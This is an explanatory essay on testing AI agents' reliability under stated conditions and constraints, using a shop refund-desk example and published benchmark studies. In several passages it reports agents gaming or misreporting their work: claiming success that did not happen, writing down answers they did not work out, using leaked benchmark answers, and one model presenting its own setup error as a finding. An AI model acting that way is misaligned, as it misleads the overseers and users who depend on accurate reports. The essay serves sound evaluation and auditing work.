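# Testing the Reliability of AI Agents Under Stated Conditions and Constraints

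## What reliability means and what a test must state

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. Companies use agents to answer customers, change program code, update records and book travel. A reliability test measures how often an agent does such work correctly, under conditions the tester has written down and within limits the agent must keep. A single successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, because the same agent may fail on its next attempt at the same task, fail when a customer words the request differently, or finish the job by skipping a check the company requires.

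Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI, which describes systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, and Anthropic, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent argue that the loose term makes agent research harder to compare and reproduce. For a tester, the wording of the definition matters less than knowing what the system under test includes.

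Suppose an online shop wants to put an agent on its refund desk and has written 100 test tasks for it. In task 17, a customer wants a refund for a leaking kettle but means to keep the lamp she bought with it. The model cannot access the shop's database by itself. It depends on a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes messages back and forth and enforces limits. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from a fresh starting state. The harness saves every message, tool call and tool result from the run, and this full record is the trajectory. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer.

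When the run ends, a grader decides whether it succeeded. The grader can be a program, a model or a person. For task 17, a short program can do most of the grading because it can inspect the final state, meaning the contents of the files, databases and accounts that the agent could change. It should find one new refund, for the kettle, at the price the customer paid, and no other changes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses other names for several of these things (trial, transcript, outcome) but also distinguishes what an agent says from what it has done. An agent may end a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

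The guide also treats the harness and model as one thing under test. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) does the same when comparing two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot. OpenClaw completed 31% of 100 prompts and NanoBot 25%, but the sample is too small to establish a difference between them. On a more closely measured set of 23 prompts, OpenClaw took about three times as long as NanoBot and used about nineteen times as much peak memory. The model, prompt, tools, permissions and settings all affect these results, so the paper attributes them to each system as a whole. A model's score in its developer's harness is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform on the shop's refund desk.

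### The engineering definition

Engineers defined reliability long before anyone built agents from language models. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the US standards institute's AI Risk Management Framework, takes its definition from the international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. An item is reliable to the extent that it can perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Electropedia's entry *reliability* (2015), part of the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has nearly the same wording. It adds that the interval can be measured in operating cycles or distance if these suit the item better than clock time, but the unit should always be clear. It also specifies that the conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its surroundings and its maintenance. A companion entry, *reliability,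 &lt;measure&gt;*, defines reliability as a measure, the probability of performing as required over a stated interval under given conditions.

A benchmark usually yields a figure such as "the refund agent completed 82 of 100 tasks". If the grader is right, that success rate covers the "as required" part of the definition, but it doesn't state the interval or the conditions.

For a refund desk, the interval is most naturally measured in requests. If the desk handles 200 a day and the agent gets each one right with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance of a day without a failure is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,000. The shop should expect an average of ten failures a day. Whether it can tolerate them depends on what they are (a needless question about the order number, or money sent to the wrong card), which the success rate doesn't measure. One run per task also doesn't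 show whether the same 18 tasks would fail again. An agent that always fails the same 18 tasks can get the same score as one that fails any task 18% of the time, but only in the first case could the shop route those tasks to a human. Distinguishing the two takes repeated runs, which can be summarized with pass^k, the chance that all k runs at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

The conditions matter just as much. The figure of 82 comes from one wording of each request, from tools that happened to work, and from whatever mixture of easy and hard requests the test's writers chose. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the kinds of request that occur in real use and how often each occurs. Because these profiles differ, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the same software can be much more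 reliable for one user than for another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that, in the earlier paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. By a weighted average, a user who brings nine questions of the easier sort for every hard one gets 87.3% right answers, and a user with the opposite mixture gets 58.8%. These mixtures are illustrative, as were those in the original evaluation, which nobody had measured, but the arithmetic holds for any agent whose success varies with the type of request.

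Reliability is distinct from robustness and security. The same ISO/IEC specification defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, so a robustness test compares performance across several sets of conditions, while a reliability test uses one fixed set. Security concerns opponents who try to make the system fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study of 15 models, excludes attacks and counts only natural variation and incidental faults. The refund desk's test will do the same, so it will include a customer who mistypes an order number but leave a fraudster who plants instructions in a return label to a separate test.

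### Three levels of question

A tester can ask three questions about the refund agent, each requiring more evidence than the last. Can it complete the task at all? How often does it complete the task under stated conditions? How often does it do so while staying within the added constraints, the limits on what it may do or spend?

Suppose the shop runs each of its 100 tasks ten times, for 1,000 runs, and the agent succeeds at least once on 96 of the tasks. This shows that the agent is capable of completing those 96 tasks with the tools it has, but not how reliably it does so. Suppose also that 820 of the 1,000 runs reach the correct final state. The success rate is then 82%, and the shop can claim that rate for the conditions it wrote down. A reviewer then reads the trajectories and finds that in 90 of the 820 runs, the agent either never checked the customer's identity or issued the refund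 before the customer had agreed to it. That leaves 730 runs, or 73% of the total, that complete the task without breaking a constraint.

All of these figures describe the same agent in the same week. A developer deciding whether a new model is worth the trouble can reasonably look at the 96%. The manager deciding whether the agent may work unattended needs the 73% and an account of what happened in the other 27%. The rate of rule-keeping alone is a poor substitute for the joint figure, because an agent that turns every customer away breaks no refund rule.

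People in the field often use the word more loosely, calling an agent reliable after a high score from a single pass through a benchmark. Salman and colleagues use it only for repeated attempts under fixed conditions and do not apply it to their own single-run comparison, which seems right.

### From one run to repeated runs, rules and side effects

Agent benchmarks have addressed these questions in roughly the same order. SWE-bench gives a coding agent reported faults in software projects and measures the percentage it fixes. Terminal-Bench scores completion of command-line tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that most public leaderboards for agents still rank systems by a single outcome score like these. Rabanser and colleagues add that the score typically comes from one run in a fixed environment, so it does not show whether the agent would succeed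 if it tried the same task again later.

The move to repeated runs came in June 2024 with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the company Sierra. It has 115 customer service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, the agent talks with a simulated user, must follow a written policy, and calls tools that read or change a database. The grader compares the final database with the only correct one and checks that the agent's replies contained the information the user needed. Since the simulated user words things differently each time, repeating a task shows whether the agent copes with ordinary variation in conversation. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks but had less than a 25% chance of succeeding in eight out of eight runs of the same task.

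In the same paper, Yao and colleagues concede that a run can pass while breaking the policy. For instance, if the agent issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, the final database is the same as if the customer had confirmed. They also ran GPT-4o with the policy document removed. On the shop tasks, its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that most of its successes depended on common sense rather than the rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A good score on final states may therefore be very weak evidence that an agent follows rules, especially when the rules are easy to guess.

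Later benchmarks began to directly grade whether agents followed the rules. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) counted a task as completed only if the agent had also kept every policy in force, which lowered the average completion rate of three web agents from 24.3% to 15.0%. AppWorld, also from 2024, checked for unwanted side effects elsewhere in the apps that its agents used. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave each task its own set of authorised actions and searched the trajectory for anything outside that set, because an agent can exceed what the user permitted and still leave a final state that looks right.

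Few benchmarks yet combine all of this. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) separates task completion from rules about the process and deliberately alters the conditions in two ways, but it never repeats a task under the same condition, and it warns against treating a high score as evidence of stability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks that checks for side effects and runs every task twenty times. The best model passed 66.5% of single runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%.

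### Conditions and constraints

Most confusion in a test's design comes from mixing up conditions and constraints. A condition is a fact about the agent's situation, such as a customer who writes in fragments, a payment tool that sometimes fails, or a long order history. A constraint is a limit the agent is expected to keep, such as a ban on refunds to a different card. The agent can violate only constraints, and the tester records each violation whether or not the agent completes the task.

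A time limit can be either a condition or a constraint, and a slow agent can get a different but valid result in each case. Suppose refund conversations should last no more than ten minutes. If the harness cuts the run off at ten minutes, the limit is a condition. An agent that needs twelve minutes fails to finish, and the tester records a failed run with no violation. If the shop instead tells the agent about the limit and lets the run continue past it, the limit is a constraint. An agent that issues the correct refund after twelve minutes has then completed the task but violated the constraint.

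Published tests contain both kinds. *Permission Denied* (2026), which examines coding agents under strict security policies, classes a failed run as a timeout if it used at least 95% of its time allowance. That allowance is a limit in the environment, as is the 30-action limit at which Yao and colleagues stop every run. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent has a limit of ten turns, which a grader checks in the transcript. Whether this is a constraint depends on whether the agent was told about it, which the sample doesn't specify. If it wasn't told, the tester is marking it down for breaking a rule it could not know, contrary to the guide's advice that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description.

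If the shop announces a limit of ten minutes and also enforces it at ten minutes, no run can exceed the limit, so the tester cannot tell whether the agent would have obeyed it. The announcement still matters as a condition, because an agent that knows about the cut-off may hurry. To observe whether the agent obeys, the tester has to make it possible to exceed the limit, for example by announcing ten minutes and cutting the run off at fifteen.

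The same reasoning applies to permissions. In *τ-bench*, the software enforces some rules. For example, it returns an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as the free baggage allowance for each class of airline passenger, appear only in the policy document, and the agent has to apply them itself when it fills in a booking. Moving a rule from the document into the software turns a constraint into a condition. This is usually better for the business, but it changes what the test measures, so success rates from before and after the move are not comparable. Testers also tend to decide too late whether it is a violation when the agent tries a forbidden refund and the tool refuses it. No money is lost, but the agent did try to break the rule, so either answer is defensible as long as the tester chooses it before the first run.

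### The refund agent's specification

The shop can now write its specification. The entries below are invented, except for the $100 refund limit, which follows Anthropic's sample task. Some entries apply only to task 17 and others to all 100 tasks.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Refund the leaking kettle at the price paid, $42 |
| Starting state | A fresh copy of the shop's database for every run; order with kettle and lamp, delivered nine days ago |
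| Tools | Find customer, check identity, read order, read policy, issue refund, send confirmation, hand over to a colleague |
| User | Simulated; opens with a complaint about the kettle, gives order number and postcode only on request, wants to keep the lamp |
| Harness and model version | Exact model version, provider and settings; commit of the harness code; full text of the instructions |
| Conditions and their frequency in use | Single item 70%, several items or part refunds 22%, requests that the policy rules out 8%; refund tool times out in 2% of calls |
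| Forbidden actions | Refund above $100 without a supervisor; refund to a card other than the original; disclosure of another customer's data |
| Required steps | Identity check before opening the order; explicit agreement from the customer before the refund |
| Protected records | The lamp's line in the order; all records of other customers |
| Budget | Fifteen messages from the agent, a limit the agent knows; cut-off by the harness after ten minutes |
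| Right outcome when the request cannot be met | No refund; an explanation that names the rule; an offer to hand over; no change to the order |

Several of these details, including the fresh database, can change a test's result. Li and colleagues require that two runs of a task share no database rows, stored tool results or side effects. If the refund from run 1 is still in the database in run 2, the agent will find the kettle already refunded, and its correct refusal to pay twice will count as a failure.

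The user entry is hard to get right, because a vague simulated user makes the correct outcome vague too. One customer in *τ-bench* wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's rules don't allow both, so her instructions specify that she takes whichever option saves more money. The team found such gaps by running the tasks, reading the trajectories and rewriting the instructions, and it ran each shop task more than 40 times. Li and colleagues split the user's knowledge into a fixed opening request and a set of facts that the user releases only when the agent asks, so an agent that never asks for the order number should do worse on the task.

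*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a good checklist for the entry on versions. The guide is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It covers tests of models but notes that its practices also apply to many agent tests. Testers should record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, and all settings and prompt templates. The provider matters because different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. In Salman and colleagues' study, two layers of evidence give different outcome labels, and readers cannot reliably trace the disagreement to its source because the main layer lacks complete software versions, model settings and details of individual runs.

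The frequencies should come from a log of real requests. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes dividing the possible requests into non-overlapping groups, each containing requests of about equal difficulty, and estimating each group's probability from its share of the log. Because a short log makes these estimates uncertain, the paper works with ranges of probabilities. Even a long log is incomplete. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* points out that important groups may be rare, privacy limits personalisation, and recorded feedback may be selective.

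The test set need not copy these proportions, and often should not. If only 8% of real requests fall outside the policy, a sample of 100 tasks in the same proportions contains eight of them, too few to learn much. Suppose the shop writes 50 single-item tasks, 30 with several items or part refunds, and 20 that the policy rules out, and the agent succeeds in 92%, 80% and 60% of the runs in these groups. The average over all 100 tasks is the 82% given earlier. Weighted by frequency in use, the rate is 0.70 × 92 + 0.22 × 80 + 0.08 × 60, or 86.8%. Both rates are correct, but for different populations of requests, and readers can't tell which one a report gives if it omits the weights.

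*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) offers a workable way to state constraints. Of its 555 tasks in customer-management software, 165 have a contract with at least one check for a forbidden action, a forbidden argument or a protected state. Forbidden arguments are easy to overlook. If an agent's job includes issuing refunds, a list of banned tools will not catch a forbidden refund of $400, so the check has to look at the amount. The result also depends on which changes count as side effects. When *Task Success Is Not Enough* counted only unauthorised changes visible to outsiders, the measured rate of side effects fell to 7.6%, although the agents' behaviour was the same.

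The last row needs filling in for every task, even those that look straightforward. A correct agent will not give a refund to a customer whose kettle arrived 14 months ago, so a grader that looks only for a refund would wrongly fail that agent. Strict rules can also make a task impossible by accident. *Permission Denied* checks for this before interpreting any agent's result, by looking for at least one solution that obeys the strictest policy. The shop can do the same by asking an experienced member of staff to work through each task with the agent's tools and permissions.

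### A published definition for comparison

Li and colleagues define a task formally as

x = (b₀, g, T, U, C)

where b₀ is the starting state of the database, g the user's goal, T the set of tools, U the behaviour of the simulated user, and C a list of checks that the agent cannot see. After the run, each check returns 1 or 0 on the basis of the final state, the side effects and, where necessary, the trajectory. The verdict is the product of all the checks,

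V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

so one failed check fails the run. Different routes to the same correct result all pass, which is an advantage over graders that compare the agent's tool calls with a fixed list.

The first four rows of the shop's specification correspond to b₀, g, T and U. The forbidden actions, required steps, protected records and the right outcome for impossible requests would all go into C, and the written descriptions of Thinkingbox tasks do contain policy limits and forbidden side effects. The paper introduces a limit on the length of the run only later, when it models the interaction mathematically. x reasonably leaves out the harness and model version, because it defines a task and not the system that attempts it. It also leaves out the frequencies, which belong to the set of tasks, so anyone who uses this definition has to add them.

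The more important difference comes from multiplying all the checks together. If the refund agent sends the money to the right card but skips the identity check, V is 0. If it gets lost and does nothing, V is also 0. Thinkingbox keeps the individual check results, but its verdict merges two failures that a shop would treat very differently. The remedy is to sort the checks into two groups before the test begins. Let G be the product of the checks on the goal and K the product of the checks on the constraints, so that V = G × K. The average of G over the runs is the success rate, 82% in the example. The average of G × K is the rate of completion within constraints, 73%. The nine-point difference comes from the 90 runs in which the agent gave the customer the right refund but broke a rule to do it.

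## Deciding whether a run succeeded

The refund agent's 82% and 73% figures are only as accurate as the grader that produced them. A grader can examine what the agent told the customer, which tools it called, the records it left, every other change it made, or all of these.

### What the grader examines

The simplest option is to grade the agent's reply. For task 17, the grader checks that the agent's last message promises the customer a $42 refund for her kettle. If the refund tool timed out and the agent didn't notice, the run would still pass even though the customer received no money.

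An action grader searches the trajectory for a call to the refund tool with the right order, item and amount. If the tool times out after the payment has gone through and the agent calls it again, the run still passes, even though the customer has been refunded twice, for a total of $84. An action grader can also fail a run that issues the correct refund. For example, a strict comparison rejects the run if the agent reads the order before the policy and the reference list has them the other way round.

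Grading the final state avoids both problems, provided the grader checks enough of it. Suppose the agent also refunded an identical kettle that the same customer bought last year. A grader that checks only the order named in the task description would find one refund of $42 and wrongly pass the run.

To catch the second refund, the grader has to compare the whole database before and after the run and fail any change that the task doesn't call for. Li and colleagues write the side effects of a run as

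e = Δ(s₀, s_T, ρ)

where s₀ is the state at the start, s_T the state at the end and ρ the trajectory. The trajectory is useful here because some effects, such as an email to the wrong customer, may leave no trace in the database. Their checks for a shop refund cover the order, the refund itself, and whether the agent modified any unrelated customer or item. In 30 of their 507 tasks, the grader also checks the final reply, for instance for agreement with what the agent actually did. CRM-Agent-Bench's checks for forbidden actions and protected states can be added in the same way.

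Under joint grading, a run passes only if it passes every check, so the tester has to combine the checks run by run. Suppose the checks on reply, actions, refund and side effects each pass in 95% of runs. The joint pass rate is 95% if the same runs fail all four checks, but 80% if no run fails more than one. The four separate pass rates are the same in both cases, so the tester can't calculate the joint rate from them. Each added check can also wrongly reject good runs. If four checks each reject 1% of good runs, independently of one another, together they reject almost 4%.

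### What programs, models and people miss

A program applies the same rule every time, but that rule covers only what its author anticipated. The rule can be too lenient, as with the second kettle, or too strict. OpenAI describes overly strict checking in coding benchmarks whose tests come from pull requests, which are code changes that developers propose to a project. Developers wrote those tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions.

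An agent can fail only because of how it packaged its result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that computes the right values but saves them in result.csv when the grader expects results.csv. The failure is fair if the task stated the file name, but otherwise the zero is little evidence about the agent's work. The paper therefore labels each check in a grader by whether it protects the result itself, a rule about the method, or the packaging.

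Model judges can handle questions that are hard to settle with code, such as whether a customer's "fine, whatever" counted as agreement to the refund, but confident language sways them. Sediqin and colleagues cite 2026 work by Advani and colleagues on agents that wrongly report success, in which no judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Sediqin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to label evidence, by a majority of three votes, and let a fixed rule decide the verdict. Voting reduces random error, but three votes from one model still share that model's biases.

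People can apply the standard the business cares about, but they are slow and disagree with each other. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three software projects to review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. People agree more consistently on narrower questions. When Sediqin and colleagues asked annotators whether an agent's last message claimed success, they agreed on 48 of 50 messages.

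For the refund desk, a reasonable division of work is to have a program check the database, a model judge whether the customer agreed, and a supervisor read a sample of both passes and failures.

### Testing the grader

A tester should try the grader on runs whose correct verdict is known. The shop could start with 20 good runs that take different routes, including some correct refusals. It could then copy each run and introduce one error into the copy: a refund of $420, a refund for the lamp, a second refund, a skipped identity check, or a message confirming a refund that was never issued. The grader should pass every original and fail every copy.

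Testers should also run the grader on an agent that does nothing. The policy rules out a refund in 20 of the shop's 100 tasks, so an idle agent leaves the database in the correct state in all 20. Unless the grader also checks for the explanation and the offer to hand over, the idle agent scores 20%.

The spoiled runs need to include different kinds of fault, as Sediqin and colleagues' test of their own detector shows. The detector looks for answers that an agent wrote down without working them out. They planted the right answer in runs that the detector had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs where nothing in the run accounted for the answer, but only 2 of 45 where executed code had written it. If they had tried only the first kind of fault, the detector would have seemed to catch nearly every planted answer.

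Random grader errors distort results more when a tester repeats the runs. Suppose a model judge wrongly fails 2% of good runs at random. A perfect agent then has a success rate of 98%, but its pass^10 is 0.98^10, or 82%, so the judge's errors make the agent look inconsistent. If instead two of 100 tasks have a wrong answer key, the same agent gets 98% on both measures. Errors that pass bad runs inflate pass@k. If the grader wrongly passes 5% of bad runs at random, an agent has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten runs on a task it can never do.

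### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

Published benchmarks contain such faults too. Cuadron, Yu, Liu and Gupta (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Yao and colleagues' 2024 airline results come from all 50 tasks, so they deserve less weight than the shop results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and classed one as verified and three as flawed. It could not judge the other four because too little information about them was public.

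Rabanser and colleagues ran their main analysis on the 26 sound airline tasks and then compared the results with those from all 50. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks. The largest improvement in reliability was in predictability, which includes whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. (After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.)

A wrong key makes an agent look overconfident because it changes the recorded result but not the agent's reported confidence. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 90 of them right. If ten of the keys are wrong, about nine of its correct answers count as failures. The measured success rate falls to about 81%, and the agent appears overconfident by about nine percentage points. A manager who believed this figure would send too many of its answers for human review.

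Consistency did not reliably improve on the sound tasks. One likely reason is that an agent graded against a wrong answer key often fails every run, which counts as perfect consistency.

Leaked answers distort scores in the opposite direction. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the results site for the same study, lists three leaks that the Princeton group found in its set-up for GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that often require web browsing. The agent could open a directory containing a file with the question and the correct answer. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, which revealed that the agent was taking a known test. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The group removed the answers from the file and the name from the paths, and blocked the common sites that host copies.

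The evidence for this was in the trajectories, and a better grader would not have caught it because the answers were correct. The same review also found faults that had been lowering scores. For example, a missing software component had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file, and the agent had a function for reading restricted files but none for writing them. Before publishing a score, a tester should read trajectories from passes as well as failures, and look closely at any group of tasks that an agent always fails.

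### What counts as finished

A grader can be free of errors and still apply the wrong standard. METR mainly studied whether maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Without knowing which patches came from an AI, they accepted or rejected each one and gave a reason, such as poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the reported problem.

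Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which they accepted human-written patches, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the automated scores were 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' before this adjustment and about 24 points higher after it.

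The adjustment is debatable because it treats the maintainers' rejections of human work as noise. METR therefore also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and the result was very similar. The automated tests also rarely failed valid patches, doing so on one of 27 problems in a small check.

The size of the gap may well have changed since the study, whose newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each agent had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer as a human developer would, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable patches. It found that passing the tests and being ready to use were very different standards for the same patches.

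Epoch AI judges a model's work as it would judge an employee's. In October 2026, its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the output against a rubric. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it.

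That conclusion held for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November round in which none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

An average like October's 65% can rise a long way before an agent finishes any task. An agent that satisfies nine of ten points on every task averages 90% but completes no tasks under joint grading. The choice of tasks also affects the results. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks lean towards work that AI can't yet do alone.

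A third option is to compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, human evaluators make this comparison for each project. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The refund desk could use METR's design. A supervisor would review 50 of the agent's conversations that passed the automated checks, mixed with 50 handled by staff, without knowing which were which. If the supervisor approves 90% of the staff's conversations and 60% of the agent's, the automated checks are missing something that matters to the shop, perhaps rudeness or a confusing explanation.

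### Runs that crash

Some runs end before there is anything to grade, because the model provider returns an error, the test database goes down or the account runs out of credit. Counting these runs as failures blames the agent for events it couldn't affect. It is easy to mistake a fault in the set-up for a finding. In one of Epoch's tasks, which required a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set those models' token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a key finding about what the models could do.

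A tester may exclude a crashed run if the cause lies outside the system under test and would have stopped the run whatever the agent did. A provider outage before the agent's first message qualifies. A timeout of the refund tool doesn't, because the shop's specification lists timeouts in 2% of calls as a condition the agent must handle. A crash in the harness doesn't qualify either if the shop intends to use the same harness with real customers.

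Sediqin and colleagues sort crashed runs by how the run ended, the text of the trajectory and the usage counters. They treat exhausted credit, a dead test environment or a run with no tool calls as a sign of infrastructure failure. The last sign can mislead in tests of a refund agent, because an agent that says "your refund is on its way" without calling any tool has itself failed badly.

Exclusion can flatter an agent because crashes are rarely spread evenly. Long, difficult conversations use more credit and memory, so they are more likely to crash, and dropping them leaves an easier test. Suppose 60 of the refund agent's 1,000 runs crashed, 40 because the test database was down and 20 because the agent repeated the same call until it hit a usage limit. The success rates are then:

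| Treatment of the 60 crashed runs | Successes / runs counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all as failures | 820 / 1,000 | 82.0% |
| Exclude the 40 database failures | 820 / 960 | 85.4% |
| Exclude all 60 | 820 / 940 | 87.2% |

The middle row is the defensible one, but readers can judge it only if they know that 40 attempts were excluded. They can then work out that the success rate would be between 82%, if all 40 would have failed, and 86%, if all would have succeeded. The tester should set the exclusion rule before seeing any results, apply it to every agent, and report the number of exclusions by cause and by task. Rerunning the excluded attempts is even better, but the report should still include the original crashes.

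Sediqin and colleagues' data show how much missing results can matter. Their detector flagged Gemini 3.6 Flash for writing down answers without working them out in 25 of 97 runs (25.8%), but could not reach a verdict on another 28. Excluding those 28 raises the rate to 36.2%, and if all 28 were bad runs, the true rate is 54.6%. Tasks can drop out too. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all five planned repeats finished on only 87 of 108 tasks. Sediqin and colleagues drew the 50 tasks they used to compare agents from those 87, so their repeat results describe tasks on which runs tend to finish.

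### Auditing a recorded pass

The "trust layer" in the title of Sediqin and colleagues' paper is a procedure for checking a score after the test without changing the score. It needs the saved trajectories and outputs, a grader the tester can rerun, and several runs of each task.

| Check | What the tester does | On the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score right? | Run the grader again on the saved output | Grade the saved copy of the database a second time |
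| Did the agent earn it? | Trace each value in the answer to its source | Find out whether the $42 came from the order or from the customer's word |
| Is the agent's report true? | Compare its last message with the new grade | Check that "I've refunded the kettle" matches an actual refund |
| Does the result hold? | Run the task five times | See whether all five runs reach the same verdict |

The second check catches runs that would pass if only the final state were graded. An agent that accepted the customer's figure without opening the order paid the right amount by luck, and it could overpay another customer who exaggerates.

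Sediqin and colleagues applied all four checks to *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded by scripts. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes by five agents survived (22.6%). On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes survived (42.2%). Most of the rejections came from rerunning the grader and repeating the task, two checks that don't require a model to judge the individual run. These reduced the 84 passes to 34 and the 180 to 90.

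These low percentages don't mean that most of the passes were false, because a pass also fails the audit if the tester can't rerun its grader offline. Without those cases, the share on *Agents' Last Exam* rises slightly, to 19 of 74. An untraceable answer also doesn't prove that an agent cheated, although the team checked 63 verdicts of untraceability by hand for two of the agents and confirmed them all.

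The procedure's fourth check has a gap because it tests only whether the five repeats agree with one another. One of the 19 surviving passes had a recorded score of 1.0, but all five of its repeats scored 0. A tester who adopts the procedure should also require the repeats to match the recorded result, which would have left 18 passes.

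## Repeating the same task under the same conditions

Once the shop trusts its grader, it can examine what happens when the agent repeats a task. Suppose the agent passed all ten runs on 58 tasks, some on 38, and none on the other four. A manager would treat these groups very differently, but the 82% success rate across the example's 1,000 runs doesn't show how large each group is.

### Three measures and their estimators

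Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds in a single run at one particular task. If the runs are independent, the chance that k runs all succeed is p^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the tasks gives the three usual measures:

pass@1 = average of p

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

At k = 1 they are all the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

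The tester never sees p, only that the agent succeeded in c of n runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out an unbiased estimator for each measure. They credit the one for pass@k to Chen and colleagues, who studied models that write code, and the one for pass^k to Yao and colleagues' τ-bench paper. For a single task,

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

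pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The second formula takes every possible set of k runs out of the n and finds the share in which all k succeeded. If the agent passes task 17 in two of four runs, there are six pairs of runs. Both runs succeeded in one of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 1/6, or 16.7%. Five of the six pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 83.3%.

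Many people instead substitute c/n for p and compute (c/n)^k, which gives 25% for task 17. This estimate is too high on average because it allows the same run to be picked twice, and a successful run paired with itself always counts as two successes. The table shows the effect for a task with a true success rate of 50%, where the correct pass^2 is 25%.

| Successes in 4 runs | Probability | Unbiased estimate of pass^2 | Shortcut |
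|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 6/16 | 16.7% | 25% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 50% | 56.25% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 31.25% |

The error can be much larger when k is close to n. If an agent passes nine of ten runs, the shortcut estimates pass^10 as 35%, even though the agent failed one of those runs.

### Two agents with the same average

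Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents. Agent A always solves 60 of the 100 tasks, solves another 30 half the time, and never solves the other ten. Agent B has a 75% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass@1 of 75%.

For pass^4, each of A's 60 safe tasks contributes 1, each of the 30 uncertain ones contributes 0.5^4 = 0.0625, and the last ten contribute 0. The total is 61.875 out of 100, so A's pass^4 is about 0.619. Each of B's tasks contributes 0.75^4, so B's pass^4 is about 0.316.

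| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 75% | 75% |
| pass^4 | 61.9% | 31.6% |
| pass@4 | 88.1% | 99.6% |

The average success rate therefore doesn't determine pass^k. An agent with a pass@1 of 75% can have a pass^4 anywhere from 31.6%, if all tasks are equally hard for it, to 75%, if it always solves 75% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The tester has to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall 75% to the fourth power would give B's figure of 31.6% for both agents.

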